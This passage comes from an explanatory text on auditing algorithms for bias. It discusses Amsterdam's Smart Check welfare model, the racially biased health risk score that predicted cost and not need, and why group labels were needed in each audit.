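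The city's account is more favorable than the journalists'. According to *Slimme Check* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2024), the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. A city spokesperson told the journalists that the city's own bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

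Project manager Paul de Koning wanted to test the model for about another year, but acknowledged that the city could not be sure it did not discriminate. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council later agreed. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It returned to a process that, in the city's own tests, had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

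### Group gaps without a test of reliance

The Smart Check audit measured gaps between groups under several definitions, but Lighthouse's published methodology includes no test of which features produced them. In the original model, applicants without Dutch citizenship had both a higher false positive rate and a higher sensitivity. A shift in scores produces this pattern, as the section on measuring errors explained. A proxy for nationality could have caused the shift, but so could real differences in how often applications contained mistakes, or caseworkers judging some people more harshly.

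A further test would have been fairly simple. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. Leaving those pairs aside, the difference in average score between groups A and B is

$$\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B = \sum_{j} \left(\bar{f}_{j,A} - \bar{f}_{j,B}\right)$$

where f is the contribution of feature j and the bars are group averages. The city could have calculated each term and returned only the averages. If the number of addresses accounted for most of the gap, for example, auditors could then have asked whether it indicated mistakes equally well in both groups.

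The published counts also covered one trait at a time. Hans de Zwart, an adviser who opposed the project, had warned that the repaired model might still treat women with a migration background unfairly. The counts could not settle this because they did not combine sex with nationality.

### Predicting cost instead of need

The best-known audit of a health algorithm found a large racial gap that did not come from a shortcut feature. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. It showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

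The researchers used a large hospital's records, which contained the algorithm's scores and patients' self-reported race, medical costs and measures of health. The algorithm did not receive race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict health care costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same level of need, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Even if the algorithm predicted costs perfectly, it could therefore give different scores to a Black patient and a White patient who were equally sick.

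Most of the tests in earlier sections would have missed this fault. The table shows what each would find for a perfect predictor of cost:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Change the patient's recorded race and resubmit | No change, because race is not an input |
| Compare errors in predicted cost by race | No gap |
| Search the errors for an unlisted shortcut | No errors to search |
| Compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score | Black patients are sicker |

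Past spending is real evidence of future spending, so an algorithm that uses it to predict cost is not taking a shortcut. The fault was choosing cost as the target, and retraining with balanced groups would have made the predictions fairer without correcting that choice.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those the score selected for extra help. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5%. Their estimate depends on how they measured health. If patients with less access to doctors have more undiagnosed illness, medical records will understate their needs.

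The algorithm's maker, Optum, repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tested a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Optum also defended the original tool as an accurate predictor of cost, its stated purpose. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, demanding that it stop using the algorithm unless it could show that it did not discriminate.

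### What each audit would have lost without group labels

| Audit | Source of group labels | Finding that required them | Finding possible without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pymetrics | Applicants' own answers | Adverse impact at individual positions | The same people failed at several positions more often than expected |
| Smart Check | The city's records | Gaps by nationality and sex, and their reversal in the pilot | The model flagged too many people and was no better than caseworkers |
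| Health risk score | Patients' answers in hospital records | Black patients were sicker at the same score | Cost is an imperfect measure of illness |

Without group labels, Amsterdam would still have known that its pilot performed poorly. But the obvious response would have been to raise the threshold and continue, since possible discrimination was the problem officials could not resolve. The city would also have had no reason to reweight the first model.

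Without data on applicants' race, the hiring study would have missed its main finding, the racial gaps. Neither the scores nor separate results for each position would have revealed them, and the data included no names from which to infer race. Paired tests like those used for résumés would also have been difficult, because nobody knows how to edit a gameplay record so that only the player's race changes.

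An auditor of the health algorithm could have discovered without race labels that equally sick patients received different scores, but might have mistaken this for ordinary imprecision in predicting need from cost. Race labels were necessary to discover that the differences systematically disadvantaged Black patients. Even with those labels, an auditor who had only scores and costs would have found little wrong, so the researchers also needed a measure of health that did not depend on spending.
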